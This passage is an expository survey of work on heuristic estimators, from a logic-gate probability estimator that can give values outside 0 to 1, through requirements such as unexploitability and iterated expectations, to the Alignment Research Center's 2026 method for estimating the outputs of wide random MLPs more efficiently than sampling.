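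Their own best attempt at a general estimator follows probabilities through a circuit of logic gates and tracks chosen correlations between them. It has a more basic problem, because it often produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. If a reasoner used these as prices, a trader could charge it more than a dollar for a share that pays at most a dollar. So this estimator can make sensible guesses about single sentences and still be inconsistent in a way that a trader can exploit.

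Later work has looked for better requirements. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) continues the search for a single framework that can handle a very large class of arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. This requirement resembles unexploitability, since a trader who could predict a reasoner's errors could profit from them.

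In 2025 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper, adopted a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as beating random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the conjecture behind this goal, that if we can estimate a quantity by random sampling, we can estimate it at least as well by analysing the structure that produces it.

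*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this is possible for one simple kind of neural network, when the network is wide and has random, untrained weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network instead of running the network on particular inputs. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method is a form of the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues found inadequate as a general estimator in 2022, with new details that make it much more accurate.

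Researchers can check these estimates by running the network on many random inputs. They can't check Con(PA) or Dyson's claim about powers of 2 this way, because no finite number of checks would confirm either one. A good record on neural networks is a reason to trust the method in arithmetic only if unnoticed connections are as harmless there as they are in those networks.
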